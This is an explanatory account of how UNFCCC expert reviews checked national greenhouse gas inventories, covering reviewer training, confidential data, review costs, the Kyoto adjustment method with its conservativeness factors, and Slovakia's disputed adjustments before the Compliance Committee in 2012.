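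New reviewers must pass a general examination and one for their sector. In 2013 the taught course ended with a three-day seminar. Trainees spent two days on a mock centralised review of real inventories and took the examinations on the third. Of the 34 people who took the examinations that April, 19 passed. Reviewers under the Kyoto Protocol had to take further courses. The draft decision on training in UNFCCC's *Report of the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice* (2003) required anyone who might calculate an adjustment to pass a separate examination on adjustments, and allowed one retake.

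Reviewers had the least training in the most complex estimation methods. In 2012 the secretariat invited more than 300 experts to take an optional course on reviewing complex models and other tier 3 methods, but only 22 had passed the examination by the autumn of 2013. Nobody took the course in the 2021 reporting cycle.

Before a review, each expert signs an agreement for expert review services. The expert promises to act in a personal capacity, objectively and neutrally, to tell the secretariat about any potential conflict of interest, to use the state's information only for that review, and to keep confidential data secret after the job ends. The draft decision of 2003 also barred the same lead reviewers from handling a state's inventory two years in a row. Rotation makes it harder for reviewers and officials to become too comfortable with each other, but new lead reviewers have to learn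 the inventory's history from old reports.

These rules cannot make the experts fully independent, because their governments put them on the roster and industrialised states are normally expected to pay for their own experts' participation. In 2013 the secretariat received 12 requests for exceptional funding from such experts, mostly from formerly communist countries.

Finding enough reviewers was always difficult. The roster had 904 names in September 2013, but only about 362 were eligible and 175 served that year. Some had retired or changed jobs, and others were too busy. One visiting team was a person short, so one of its members had to review an extra sector. By 2021 the roster had grown to 1,853 names, 643 of them qualified, but 63 of the 182 experts the secretariat invited declined. The lead reviewers had discussed paying reviewers or employing a standing group of them. They thought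 a fee might make more experts available but would not necessarily make the reviews better or faster.

### Confidential data

The more detailed an inventory is, the more likely it is to reveal business secrets. If a country has only one nitric acid plant, for example, the activity data for that category are the plant's output, which its competitors would like to know. According to the UNFCCC, the reporting guidelines therefore let a state combine categories to protect business or military information. A combined figure is hard to check, so reviewers may ask for the data behind it.

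UNFCCC's *Code of Practice for the Treatment of Confidential Information* (2003) sets out how a state can provide such data safely. The state sends a signed notice with the legal grounds for its claim and submits the data separately, on paper only. UNFCCC's procedures for the code require staff to keep the papers in a locked cabinet, log every use and leave the figures out of the emissions database. Only the lead reviewers and the reviewers for the sector concerned may read the papers, supervised by a staff member, and they may not make copies. The secretariat must exclude anyone with a known conflict of interest over the data from that state's review. During an in-country review, the state decides what to show and supervises access under its own rules. The review report may not contain any confidential information.

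Experts lose access to confidential papers when the review week ends, before the state responds to the Saturday paper and before any adjustment. They then have to rely on what they remember or wrote down under supervision. In draft decisions from 2003, negotiators asked for further work on giving reviewers access when they are neither in the country nor at the secretariat. Desk reviewers never receive confidential papers.

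A state can also refuse to provide the data. In 2013, 12 states under centralised review and five under in-country review submitted confidential information. But the UNFCCC noted that some states were classifying more and more categories as confidential, often citing national law. Without the underlying data, a centralised team could hardly review those categories.

Under the convention alone, secrecy usually led to a critical paragraph in the review report. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a lack of transparency counted as a problem and could lead to an adjustment, so a government had to weigh a company's wish for secrecy against the possible loss of emission allowances.

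### What the reviews cost and what they changed

To find out how much work the reviews took, Pulles, himself a lead reviewer, sent a questionnaire to about 200 reviewers and secretariat staff in early 2016 and received 46 replies. From their estimates he calculated that an in-country review took about 150 working days and a centralised review about 83 per state. Each expert spent six full days on the review week. Preparation took another six or seven days for an in-country review, or two days per state for a centralised one, and writing the report afterwards took more time. With about 40 reviews a year, a fifth of them in-country, the total was about 4,000 working days a year, a quarter of them worked by secretariat staff.

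That is roughly the work of 18 full-time employees. The figure is based on what the minority who replied remembered, and it excludes the time national officials spend answering questions. Even so, it seems modest for a treaty that covered most of the industrialised world.

The convention's members found the reviews hard to pay for. From 2020 the secretariat's core budget covered only one review per state every two years, and the secretariat organised individual reviews of 25 of the 43 inventories that year and 21 the next. It organised 37 individual reviews in 2022, the last year of Kyoto reviews, and 10 in 2023, according to UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories of Parties included in Annex I* (2024). *Challenges and Proposed Reforms to the UNFCCC Expert Review Process* (Hanle, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019) estimated that the Paris Agreement's reviews, which also cover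 developing countries, would need about three times as many experts and 98 review officers at the secretariat, up from about 25. It proposed paying the experts, at an estimated cost of about 4 million dollars a year.

Pulles also examined whether all this work had changed the numbers. States submit a new estimate for every past year each time they report, so he could compare five successive estimates of emissions in 2008, from the submissions of 2010 to 2014. Within each sector, most changes from one submission to the next were between 0.03 and 3 per cent, with about as many increases as decreases. National totals varied even less, and the changes were mostly within the states' reported uncertainty ranges. He concluded that the changes looked like random variation and compared the review to using a sledgehammer to crack a nut.

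Land use was the exception. For Australia, Austria, Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, some submissions showed the land-use sector as a net source of emissions in 2008 and others as a net sink. Review teams had accepted both versions. Pulles suspected that the IPCC guidance was unclear or that experts interpreted it differently, and wondered whether reviewing the sector made sense.

The results for the other sectors can be read differently. Officials may check their work more carefully in spring because they expect foreign experts to review it in September. They would then correct many errors before submitting, and later submissions would differ little from the first. But later submissions would also differ little if the reviews had no effect. Pulles acknowledges that reviews may deter cheating, but his data cannot show how much. For that he would need similar inventories that nobody reviewed,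 and by 2010 reviews had been compulsory for seven years. He reasonably left out submissions from before 2007 because the review process was still developing, but it probably changed the most in those years.

GAO's study offers two rough versions of the missing comparisons. Germany's 2001 submission and Japan's 2000 submission had no written report explaining the figures, whereas by 2009 nearly all Annex I Parties routinely provided one. GAO also looked at unreviewed inventories from seven large developing countries and found most of them outdated and of lower quality. Both comparisons fit the view that reviews help, but other factors could also explain the differences. Annex I Parties would have gained experience anyway, and developing countries had looser reporting rules and poorer data.

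Pulles's evidence is stronger against the idea that reviewers corrected many large underestimates. For years with an emissions limit, Kyoto reviewers looked mainly for estimates that were too low, so their corrections should have raised later figures. But increases and decreases were roughly equal in number, so such corrections were probably few or small, or other changes offset them. Pulles could not separate the recalculations that reviewers prompted from those that states made for their own reasons.

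However, he went too far in calling changes within the uncertainty range technically irrelevant. A state might emit about 100 million tonnes a year, with an uncertainty of 5 per cent, and leave out a source of 1 million tonnes. Adding the source would change the total by much less than the uncertainty, but it would still bring the total closer to the truth on average, because most of the other errors are the same before and after. The omission also matters legally, because over five years it would give the state 5 million tonnes of allowances that it should not have.

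Pulles proposed that reviewers ignore any issue smaller than a third or a half of the uncertainty range, as long as the state had a sound system for compiling its inventory. Under that rule, reviewers would ignore the missing million tonnes. The rule would also allow the largest errors in the least certain inventories. Russia's uncertainty was 40 per cent, so even with the one-third threshold, reviewers could ignore an error of up to about 13 per cent of national emissions. Pulles accepted that small errors matter when a state is close to its target, but considered this unlikely and wrote that it had not happened in the first commitment period.

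Experts told GAO that the process was rigorous and the reviewers well qualified. But GAO found that the secretariat could not independently assess concerns about inconsistent reviews and a shortage of reviewers, and it recommended stronger quality assurance. GAO's favourable view of the seven Annex I inventories is weaker evidence that the reviews worked, because it came largely from the review reports. Hanle and colleagues went further and credited the reviews directly with "material improvements in the quality of information reported". Pulles, a co-author, had not necessarily changed his mind, because he had already written in 2016 that reviews made inventories more transparent and complete. He had doubted whether they changed the totals.

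## How Kyoto reviewers replaced a deficient figure

Review teams could directly change a state's total only through an adjustment. The main rules for adjustments are in UNFCCC decision 20/CMP.1 and its attached technical guidance. Negotiators intended adjustments to give states an incentive to submit complete and accurate inventories, and a state whose total was adjusted still had to produce a proper estimate of its own.

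In an invented example, a state has one large nitric acid plant, which makes 200,000 tonnes of acid a year and emits nitrous oxide as a by-product. The state's officials assume an emission factor of 5 kilograms of nitrous oxide per tonne of acid, so they report emissions of 1,000 tonnes. They say this factor comes from measurements at the plant but never send the measurements to the reviewers. A default factor of 6 kilograms per tonne, also invented, would give an estimate of 1,200 tonnes.

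### Grounds for an adjustment

A team could make an adjustment if an estimate was missing, if the state did not follow the IPCC's methods, or if the state had explained the estimate too poorly for anyone to check. Under decision 22/CMP.1, which governs the reviews, a team had to assume that an estimate broke the IPCC rules if the state did not provide the data needed to assess it. The team in the example therefore does not have to show that 5 kilograms is wrong.

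A wide uncertainty range alone did not justify an adjustment. Neither did an entry in the wrong category, as long as moving it left the total unchanged. If a state had counted a steelworks' fuel under power stations, for example, the review team would recommend a correction but not make an adjustment.

Review teams could adjust base-year figures during an initial review before the commitment period. After that, they could normally adjust only the latest year under review. Suppose a team reviewing a state's inventory in 2011 found that the state had used a faulty emission factor since 2008. The team could adjust the figure for 2009, the latest year in that inventory. The 2008 figure, which an earlier team had accepted, would stand unless the state had recalculated it.

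In December 2015, negotiators in Paris adopted revised UNFCCC rules for the second commitment period, which added a minimum size for adjustments. A review team could start an adjustment only if it expected the change to exceed a threshold set in the convention's reporting guidelines.

### Forty-seven weeks

The review guidelines set a deadline for each step. For an inventory due on 15 April, the latest possible dates were as follows:

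| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The team sends the state a list of problems | 25 weeks after the due date | 7 October |
| The state answers | 6 weeks | 18 November |
| The team calculates any adjustments and sends a draft report | 8 weeks | 13 January |
| The state comments and accepts or rejects the adjustments | 4 weeks | 10 February |
| The team completes its report | 4 weeks | 10 March |

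The whole review had to end within a year of the due date, including the four extra weeks that a state could get if its national language was not an official language of the United Nations.

The six weeks after the list of problems mattered most to the state. In the example, officials could send the plant's measurements in that time, or drop the 5-kilogram figure and submit a revised estimate of 1,200 tonnes. If the team accepted either answer, it would make no adjustment and add no caution.

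A state that did not respond to a proposed adjustment in time was treated as accepting it. If the state objected, the review team sent the objection and its own recommendation to the Compliance Committee, as it did when Slovakia disputed several adjustments in 2012. The review report had to include the original and adjusted figures, the reason for the change, the data and method used, an explanation of why the result was conservative, and advice on how the state could fix the problem.

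Eight weeks is a short time for experts who have returned to their usual jobs. UNFCCC's *Report of the second workshop on adjustments* (2003) describes a trial in which experienced inventory experts calculated simulated adjustments under draft rules. They could produce a figure for any category, but they needed a lot of time and interpreted the rules differently, especially on how to make a figure conservative. The draft came from a workshop in Athens the year before and, according to UNFCCC's *Report of a workshop to elaborate draft technical guidance on adjustments* (2002), listed the possible methods without ranking them. After the trial, 41 national experts met in Lisbon, ranked the methods and agreed to use a table of fixed factors.

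### Choosing the replacement

The team was supposed to replace as little as possible. If the emission factor was the only faulty component, the team replaced only that and kept the state's activity data. In the example, it keeps the 200,000 tonnes of acid and changes the emission factor from 5 kilograms to 6. If several components were faulty, or if the state's model was too complex for the team to change just one part, the team replaced the whole estimate.

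The guidance lists five basic methods for replacing a whole estimate, in order of priority. Some use a driver, a figure such as population or economic output that rises and falls with the emissions and is easier to find.

| Priority | Method | How it might work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | IPCC tier 1 | Multiply acid output by the default emission factor |
| 2 | Extrapolation | Continue the trend of the state's accepted estimates for earlier years |
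| 3 | Extrapolation with a driver | Scale an accepted estimate by the change in fertiliser production |
| 4 | Correlation within the inventory | Derive methane from burning fuel from the carbon dioxide figure |
| 5 | Average of similar countries | Multiply their average emissions per tonne of fertiliser by the state's fertiliser production |

The team moved down the list only when it lacked the data for a higher method, with one exception. If a state had a sound series of estimates with no more than two years missing, simple extrapolation was the best choice. This makes sense because a tier 1 figure in the middle of a series of detailed estimates could create a jump unrelated to emissions.

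Reviewers used the average of similar countries only as a last resort. They had to exclude the state under review and any country whose figures for that category had needed an adjustment. They could use only data that had already passed review, which were a year behind, so they had to extrapolate them.

For all of these methods, teams used the state's own data first, unless those data were the problem. They were not supposed to search at length for other national data or produce new data. Instead, they turned next to a list of recommended international sources, and one criterion for the list was that the countries themselves had originally generated the data. An adjustment was therefore a standard calculation from available statistics, and seldom an independent check on what the state had emitted.

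The team also had to keep related categories consistent. For example, if it replaced the number of cattle used to estimate methane from digestion, it had to use the new number to estimate emissions from manure.

### Multiplying by a conservativeness factor

The result so far is roughly a best estimate. To make it conservative, the team multiplied it by a factor from a published table:

adjusted estimate = M × CF

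M is the component that the team replaced, or the whole estimate if it replaced everything. CF is the conservativeness factor. The table has separate factors for each category and gas, and for emission factors, activity data and whole estimates. All of them come from five bands of uncertainty:

| Uncertainty | Value assigned to the band | Factor for emissions in a commitment-period year | Factor for emissions in the base year |
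|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 7% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Over 10%, up to 30% | 20% | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Over 30%, up to 50% | 40% | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Over 50%, up to 100% | 75% | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Over 100% | 150% | 1.37 | 0.73 |

The drafters took most of the uncertainties from the IPCC's good practice guidance, either directly or by using the error propagation formula to combine input uncertainties. Where the IPCC had no figure, they used expert judgement. UNFCCC's *Completion of the technical guidance on methodologies for adjustments* (2005) explains how the secretariat later fitted forests and other land uses into the same bands. If a category was not in the table, the team used the factor for a similar one.

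For nitric acid, the conservativeness factor is 1.21 for the emission factor, 1.06 for activity data and 1.37 for the whole estimate. If the team in the example replaces only the emission factor, the new emission factor is 6 × 1.21 = 7.26 kilograms per tonne, and the adjusted figure is 1,452 tonnes. If the state's production figures are also unreliable and the team has to replace the whole estimate, the adjusted figure is 1,200 × 1.37 = 1,644 tonnes.

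In another version of the case, the state can document its 5 kilograms but has understated its production, which was 240,000 tonnes according to international statistics. The team then keeps the 5 kilograms and multiplies the production figure by 1.06, which gives 1,272 tonnes. The best estimate is 1,200 tonnes in all three versions, so the results differ only because the team can keep different amounts of the state's work.

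These amounts are small for a national inventory, but the Kyoto accounts for 2008 to 2012 counted a tonne of nitrous oxide as 310 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Raising the figure from 1,000 to 1,452 tonnes would therefore use up about 140,000 more tonnes of the state's allowances for that year.

### Where the five factors come from

According to the guidance, the factors are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the uncertainty range, assuming the possible values follow a lognormal distribution. The guidance gives no formula, but a reconstructed one reproduces the published numbers exactly.

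In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Suppose the best estimate M is the median, so the true value is equally likely to be above or below it. Suppose also that an uncertainty U means the 95 per cent range runs from M ÷ (1 + U) to M × (1 + U). An uncertainty of 150 per cent (U = 1.5) then gives a range of 0.4 to 2.5 times the best estimate. An ordinary bell curve would not work here because its range would extend below zero, and a nitric acid plant cannot have negative emissions.

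On a bell curve, the upper end of the 95 per cent range is 1.96 standard deviations above the middle. The standard deviation of the logarithm is therefore:

σ = ln(1 + U) ÷ 1.96

The 75th percentile is 0.6745 standard deviations above the middle. Converting back from logarithms gives the factor:

CF = e^(0.6745 × σ) = (1 + U)^(0.6745 ÷ 1.96)

The exponent is about 0.344, so the factor is close to the cube root of 1 + U. For the band with an assigned uncertainty of 75 per cent, 1.75 to the power of 0.344 is 1.21. The 25th percentile is below the median by the same ratio, so the base-year factor is the reciprocal, 0.82.

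After rounding, this formula reproduces all ten factors in the table. An ordinary bell curve reproduces only the factors for the lowest band and gives 1.52 for the highest, where the published factor is 1.37. So the reconstruction is very probably right, although the drafters may have written the calculation differently.

### Why the base year goes the other way

A higher estimate of base-year emissions gave a state more allowances, so the conservative estimate was a low one, and the factors for the base year were below 1.

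Suppose the plant in the example made the same amount of acid in the base year, and the state used the same undocumented factor of 5 kilograms per tonne and again reported 1,000 tonnes. The team replaces the emission factor and gets 200,000 tonnes × 6 kilograms per tonne × 0.82, which is 984 tonnes. If the state's limit is 92 per cent of base-year emissions, each tonne the team removes from the base year lowers the state's allowed emissions by 4.6 tonnes over the five-year commitment period.

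If a later team also adjusts a year in the commitment period, the accounts will show 984 tonnes in the base year and 1,452 tonnes in the later year, a 48 per cent increase at a plant where nothing has changed. The state's own figures, though deficient, showed no change, and the default factor would have shown none either without the added caution. A consistent error largely cancels out when a state's emissions are compared with its own base year, but conservative adjustments to both years remove this advantage. UNFCCC warned in a footnote to the Athens draft that conservative adjustments could make the base year inconsistent with the commitment period, but the final rules kept the opposite factors.

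The direction also reverses for anything that reduces the total, so a conservative estimate of how much carbon dioxide a forest absorbed in 2010 is a low one. The UNFCCC's tables for the second commitment period treat methane that landfill operators capture the same way. A state subtracts this methane from its emissions, so the factor for a commitment-period year is below 1.

### No adjustment in the state's favour

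An adjustment could never give a state a better result than its own estimate. If the state in the example had reported 1,500 tonnes, the team could not have lowered the figure to 1,452. In the base year, the team could not have raised the figure. If the default emission factor had been 7 kilograms, the calculation would have given 1,148 tonnes, but the state's figure would have stayed at 1,000.

Adjustments were meant to protect other states from a total that was too favourable, so they never improved a state's own position, even when that would have made the total more accurate. A state that overestimated its emissions mainly hurt itself, and it could correct the error by submitting a better estimate with evidence. If adjustments could also have improved a state's position, a government could have submitted a careless high figure and left the reviewers to lower it.

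The rule on when reviewers could adjust an estimate went through three versions. The UNFCCC's *Draft technical guidance on methodologies for adjustments under Article 5, paragraph 2* (2003) ruled out any adjustment of an estimate that already erred against the state. The rules for the first commitment period ruled out only adjustments that would have helped the state. Under those rules, a review team could conclude that a base-year figure of 1,000 tonnes was probably too low, since the default method gave 1,200, and still reduce it to 984. The 2015 revision restored the 2003 draft's rule, under which the 1,000 would stand. That rule is better because a state whose figure is already unfavourable to itself has gained nothing from its error.

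### When a team could depart from the table

Under paragraph 57 of the guidance, a team could in exceptional cases use another approach if it considered the standard result either not conservative or overly conservative. It had to explain the technical reason in its report. Under a footnote, for a year in the commitment period, the team could depart from the table if it believed that the true emissions were probably higher than the adjusted figure or probably "much lower".

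Suppose the reviewers know that the plant is old, has no equipment to destroy nitrous oxide, and probably emits 9 kilograms per tonne. Its emissions would then be 1,800 tonnes, so the team could choose a figure above the standard result of 1,452. If the plant had installed such equipment and probably emitted only 2 kilograms per tonne, its emissions would be 400 tonnes. The team could then choose a figure below 1,452, but not below the 1,000 tonnes the state had reported.

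This flexibility partly undid the consistency that the table was supposed to bring. Negotiators seem to have known this, since in decision 21/CMP.1 they asked the lead reviewers to recommend a common approach to paragraph 57 and, if necessary, limits on the teams' freedom. The lead reviewers could also propose changes to the factors and the bands.

### Replacing an adjustment later

A state had until April 2014, when its inventory for 2012 was due, to replace an adjustment for a commitment-period year with a better estimate. The new estimate counted only if a review team accepted it, and if the team refused, the Compliance Committee decided. In the example, if the state sent measurements of 5.5 kilograms per tonne, the figure would fall from 1,452 to 1,100 tonnes.

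A base-year adjustment was permanent, probably because states could hardly trade allowances if the number each had received might still change. If the same measurements show that the plant emitted 1,100 tonnes in the base year, the accounts still use 984. The difference of 116 tonnes reduces the state's allowance over the commitment period by 534 tonnes of nitrous oxide, or about 165,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. A state therefore had far more reason to settle a base-year problem during the review than to put it off.

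### Is the 75th percentile cautious enough?

If the uncertainty range is right, there is still a one-in-four chance that true emissions exceed the adjusted figure. This fits badly with the aim of decision 20/CMP.1, to ensure that states do not underestimate emissions, but better with the technical guidance, which uses the "likely true value" for comparison. The Lisbon report records that the experts agreed on how to derive the factors, but gives no argument for choosing the 75th percentile over a higher one.

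Under the reconstructed formula, the 95th percentile would give factors from 1.06 in the lowest band to 2.16 in the highest. The adjusted figure for the nitric acid plant would be about 1,920 tonnes if the team replaced only the emission factor, and about 2,590 if it replaced the whole estimate. A state would probably be much more willing to dispute the second figure, which is more than twice the best estimate, than a figure 37 per cent above that estimate.

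The 75th percentile also gives more protection than the one-in-four chance of understating emissions suggests. In the band with a factor of 1.21, the average of the possible true values is only 1.04 times the best estimate, so across many adjustments the accounts would overstate emissions. Independent errors also partly cancel, so if a team adjusts four equal-sized categories in that band, the chance that their combined emissions exceed the adjusted total is about 13 per cent.

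However, this arithmetic holds only if the state knows no more than the reviewers. A government with a single nitric acid plant, for example, can often find out what the plant emits. It then has a reason to submit the evidence if the true figure is below the adjustment, and to accept the adjustment if the true figure is higher. Suppose reviewers make 200 adjustments, of which 50 are too low and 150 too high. If states replace half of the high ones with better estimates, 125 adjustments remain and 40 per cent of them are too low. Nobody has shown how often states behaved this way, but where they did, the remaining adjustments were less cautious as a group than the 75th percentile implies.

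The factors also depend on uncertainty estimates that may be wrong. The table's factor of 1.21 for nitrous oxide from wastewater implies an uncertainty of between 50 and 100 per cent. If Finland's figure of 419 per cent is right, the formula would require a factor of 1.76, and 1.21 is only at about the 59th percentile. Even where the uncertainty estimate is right, the factor cannot correct a default method badly suited to the country. For the old plant that emits 9 kilograms per tonne, choosing a better emission factor matters more than choosing a higher percentile.

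The 75th percentile was probably cautious enough for national emissions, because a single category is usually a small part of the total. For a state that emits 92 million tonnes a year, using the 95th percentile for the nitric acid plant's emission factor would add only about 0.16 per cent to the total. The case for a higher percentile is much stronger if a limit applies to one declared figure, because errors in other categories could not then offset a mistake.

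## Slovakia's disputed adjustments in 2012

When a state rejected an adjustment, the enforcement branch of the Compliance Committee, a panel that worked much like a court, decided the matter. In 2012, Slovakia brought the branch a dispute of this kind over less than 1 per cent of the country's emissions.

Slovakia's Kyoto target was to cut emissions by 8 per cent from 1990 levels, and by 2009 they had fallen by 41.5 per cent with the move to a market economy. The adjustments could therefore only reduce its surplus of allowances.

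### Fourteen adjustments

Six experts visited Bratislava from 22 to 27 August 2011 and reported their findings in the UNFCCC's *Report of the individual review of the annual submission of Slovakia* (2012). Tinus Pulles, one of the two lead reviewers, later concluded that reviews hardly changed national totals.

The larger problem was road transport. Slovakia used COPERT IV, a computer model that calculates emission factors from data such as vehicle types, average speeds and mileage. In the 2011 inventory, the nitrous oxide factor for petrol in 2008 was a fifth lower than in the previous year's inventory. When the reviewers asked why, Slovak officials could not explain the drop because the model had calculated the factor.

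The team put the question on its list of problems. In October, Slovakia responded with new estimates from a later version of the model and changed its fuel data. Together, these revisions lowered its estimate of transport emissions for 2009 by 33,000 tonnes. Slovakia did not explain the values it had entered into the model or why it had changed the fuel data. The reviewers now had more changes to understand, and they could not confirm that the fuel in the model matched the fuel Slovak vehicles had used.

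The other problem was fluorinated gases, which manufacturers use in products such as insulating foam and medical inhalers. Slovakia had reported several uses of these gases as "not occurring". The reviewers doubted this because neighbouring countries with similar economies had emissions from these uses. Slovakia then estimated 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent from foam but gave no evidence that the other uses were absent.

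The team recommended nine adjustments for transport and five for fluorinated gases, for both 2008 and 2009. The figures for 2008, in thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, were as follows:

| Source | Slovakia's figure | Adjusted figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrous oxide from petrol | 36.3 | 214.1 | 177.8 |
| Carbon dioxide from diesel | 4,321.7 | 4,401.9 | 80.2 |
| Nitrous oxide from diesel | 28.4 | 88.4 | 60.0 |
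| Carbon dioxide from petrol | 2,074.8 | 2,103.8 | 29.0 |
| Five smaller transport items | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Foam | 0.01 | 23.9 | 23.8 |
| Inhalers and other aerosols | none | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Solvents and fire extinguishers (three items) | none | 6.6 | 6.6 |

Together, the fourteen adjustments raised Slovakia's emissions total for 2008 by 396.00 thousand tonnes, from 48,195.21 to 48,591.21, and its total for 2009 by 349.89 thousand tonnes. Both increases were about 0.8 per cent. Nine of the adjustments each added 0.03 per cent or less to the 2008 total, and the smallest added 110 tonnes. The minimum size for adjustments that negotiators introduced in 2015 would probably have ruled out most of these nine.

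### How the team got its numbers

Nitrous oxide from petrol made up 45 per cent of the increase for 2008. Slovakia had used an emission factor of 4.03 kilograms per terajoule of fuel energy. The team replaced it with the IPCC default of 20 and multiplied that by the conservativeness factor of 1.21, which gave 24.20. Most of this increase came from the default, which alone would have put emissions at 177,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The conservativeness factor added another 37,000 tonnes.

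The whole increase in carbon dioxide came from the conservativeness factor of 1.02. Dividing the adjusted diesel figure by 1.02 gives 4.316 million tonnes, slightly less than the 4.322 million that Slovakia had reported. The same is true of petrol. The default method therefore did not indicate that Slovakia had underestimated these emissions, but the rules of the time still let the team raise the figures. The two adjustments added 109,000 tonnes, more than a quarter of the total adjustment for 2008. The team probably could not have made these adjustments under the 2015 rules, which protected estimates that already erred against the state.

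For the fluorinated gases, the team took average emissions per person in other formerly communist countries and multiplied them by Slovakia's population. This is the last of the five methods in the guidance, and the results depended heavily on the choice of countries. For foam, the average across eight countries was 3.64 kilograms per person, but the median was only 0.95, because Bulgaria (13.87) and Poland (8.31) raised the average. The team used only the Czech Republic for solvents and only Romania for sulphur hexafluoride in fire extinguishers. It excluded countries that reported no such emissions, which made the averages higher.

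The team also seems to have made a small mistake with methane from biofuels. It listed the correct conservativeness factor, 1.12, but its result matches 1.21, the factor for nitrous oxide. The difference is 56 tonnes.

### Slovakia's objections

In its written submission to the enforcement branch, Slovakia (2012) admitted that its inventory had not been transparent enough but denied that it had underestimated its emissions. It said it had changed the model version because an earlier review team had asked for consistent figures back to 1990. It pointed out that COPERT's methods were published and peer-reviewed, and that it used only the model's own emission factors. It also objected to the replacement of a detailed tier 3 method with tier 1 defaults.

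The best evidence in the submission was a comparison with nine other European countries. Their nitrous oxide factors for petrol in 2009 ranged from 1.1 kilograms per terajoule in Switzerland to 18.0 in the Czech Republic, and Slovakia's was 4.2. Slovakia chose the countries itself, but all nine factors were below the default of 20, so the adjusted figure of 24.20 was probably much too high. The comparison still did not answer the reviewers' question. Even a well-tested model gives wrong results if the user enters the wrong number of cars or the wrong mileage, and reviewers cannot check these inputs without seeing them.

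On fluorinated gases, Slovakia reasonably objected to averages based on one or two countries, but its own choice of countries favoured low estimates. For foam, it proposed using the Czech Republic and Hungary, which had low emissions. For inhalers, it wanted to exclude the Czech Republic, where emissions were high, arguing that Czech companies manufactured them. It offered new estimates of 2,000 tonnes for foam and 6,600 for inhalers in 2008, and still reported nothing for solvents and the disputed fire-extinguisher gases. Its total was less than a fifth of the team's 46,000 tonnes, but by submitting the new estimates Slovakia conceded that "not occurring" had been wrong for two of the uses.

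### The hearing and the ruling

Review teams could refer a possible breach of the rules to the Compliance Committee as a "question of implementation". Pulles's team referred both the disputed estimates and wider failings in how Slovakia compiled its inventory. Because such failings could affect a state's right to trade allowances, the committee's enforcement branch used an expedited procedure, and it dealt with the adjustments at the same time.

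| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 August 2011 | The review team gives Slovakia its list of problems |
| October 2011 | Slovakia responds and revises its estimates |
| 20 March 2012 | Slovakia receives the draft report |
| 17 April | Slovakia rejects the adjustments |
| 8 May | The team's final report reaches the committee's secretariat |
| 1 June | The branch decides to take the case |
| 4 July | The branch receives Slovakia's written submission |
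| 10–11 July | The branch holds a hearing in Bonn |
| 14 July | The branch rules on the adjustments |

At the hearing, Slovakia finally explained the values it had used in COPERT. Two invited experts, one of them Pulles, advised that the nine transport adjustments were no longer necessary, and that the calculations for fluorinated gases could take account of national circumstances if Slovakia explained these properly. Slovakia then accepted the five adjustments for fluorinated gases. This carried little risk, because Slovakia had already put its own new estimates for foam and inhalers into its 2012 inventory, and these would replace the adjustments if the next review team accepted them.

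UNFCCC's *Decision on a disagreement whether to apply adjustments to inventories* (2012) records the outcome. The branch entered Slovakia's own figures for transport and the adjusted figures for fluorinated gases in the Kyoto accounts. This reduced the total adjustment for 2008 from 396,000 tonnes to 46,000, about 0.1 per cent of national emissions, and about the same amount remained for 2009.

The branch found Slovakia's use of the model "sufficiently transparent", which concerns the explanation, not the accuracy of the figures. Its published decision omits the values Slovakia presented, so outsiders cannot judge how good the explanation was. Both experts said Slovakia could have avoided the adjustments by answering the reviewers' questions properly in 2011.

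Accepting the explanation so late weakened the six-week deadline, because states have much less reason to meet it if they can wait until the hearing to provide what reviewers requested months earlier. But refusing would have left a figure in the accounts that the experts no longer supported, and Slovakia could have replaced it with a better estimate anyway. The branch's decision made the accounts more accurate, and the public hearing was probably unpleasant enough to discourage other states from delaying on purpose.

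The dispute took almost eleven months from the start of the review to the ruling, and the branch needed only about nine weeks of that. A longer delay came earlier, when the draft report, due on 5 December 2011, arrived 15 weeks late. Slovakia complained in its comments on the draft that this left too little time to use the recommendations in its next inventory, which it submitted in April.

### The failings behind the figures

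Article 5, paragraph 1, of the Kyoto Protocol required every state with an emissions limit to have a national system, the institutions and procedures that produce its inventory. The reviewers considered Slovakia's system vulnerable. Its small permanent staff relied on outside contractors, who often obtained data through personal contacts. Some of these contractors were unavailable during the review, and the team received some of Slovakia's answers only on the Friday morning, shortly before it had to present its findings.

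Slovakia promised improvements in October 2011, but the team found the plan vague and some of the measures badly chosen. One measure was to obtain a quality certificate for the national system, although the institute running it already had the same certificate.

The experts told the branch that the adjustments were a symptom of these structural problems. Slovakia disagreed, arguing that it had fixed the failings or that those remaining were trivial. It asked the branch to drop the case or pass it to the committee's facilitative branch, which advised and helped states. The enforcement branch refused because Slovakia had not yet resolved problems with mandatory requirements.

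The branch issued a preliminary finding of non-compliance on 14 July, the same day as its ruling on the adjustments. Slovakia did not contest the finding further, and it became final on 17 August. In UNFCCC's *Final decision* (2012), the branch described the fault as a "partial operational impairment", meaning that Slovakia had a national system but parts of it had not worked properly during the review. This breached Article 5 but did not cost Slovakia its trading rights. The branch declared Slovakia non-compliant and gave it three months to submit a plan.

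Slovakia submitted the plan on 20 September, and a new team visited the country in early October. The branch approved the plan later that month but would not close the case until it had the new team's report, which came in June 2013. According to UNFCCC's *Decision on resolution of the questions of implementation* (2013), the reviewers found a larger inventory team, regular training and firmer agreements between institutions. The branch closed the case on 4 July 2013, although Slovakia had not finished every measure. Data on composted industrial waste, for example, would not come until its 2014 inventory.

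The branch spent about nine weeks on the disputed numbers and more than a year on the system that produced them. Giving the system more time seems right, because the adjustments changed two years of emissions estimates by less than 1 per cent, while an inventory office that cannot answer questions may produce faulty figures every year. Pulles later proposed that reviewers ignore small errors, but only in states with a sound system for compiling their inventories, and Slovakia would not have qualified in 2011.

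### A reviewer who advised the tribunal

The branch asked for advice from Pulles, who had led the review that Slovakia was disputing, and from Daniela Romano of Italy, who had not been on the review team. It explained in UNFCCC's *Decision on expert advice* (2012) that the case was highly technical and that it wanted one lead reviewer and one expert from outside the team.

There are good practical reasons for this. Pulles knew why his team had made each calculation and could answer questions that the written report did not cover. A newcomer would have had to learn a long and complicated file in less than two weeks. The experts had no vote, and Pulles was evidently willing to change his mind, since he and Romano advised the branch to drop nine of his own team's fourteen adjustments.

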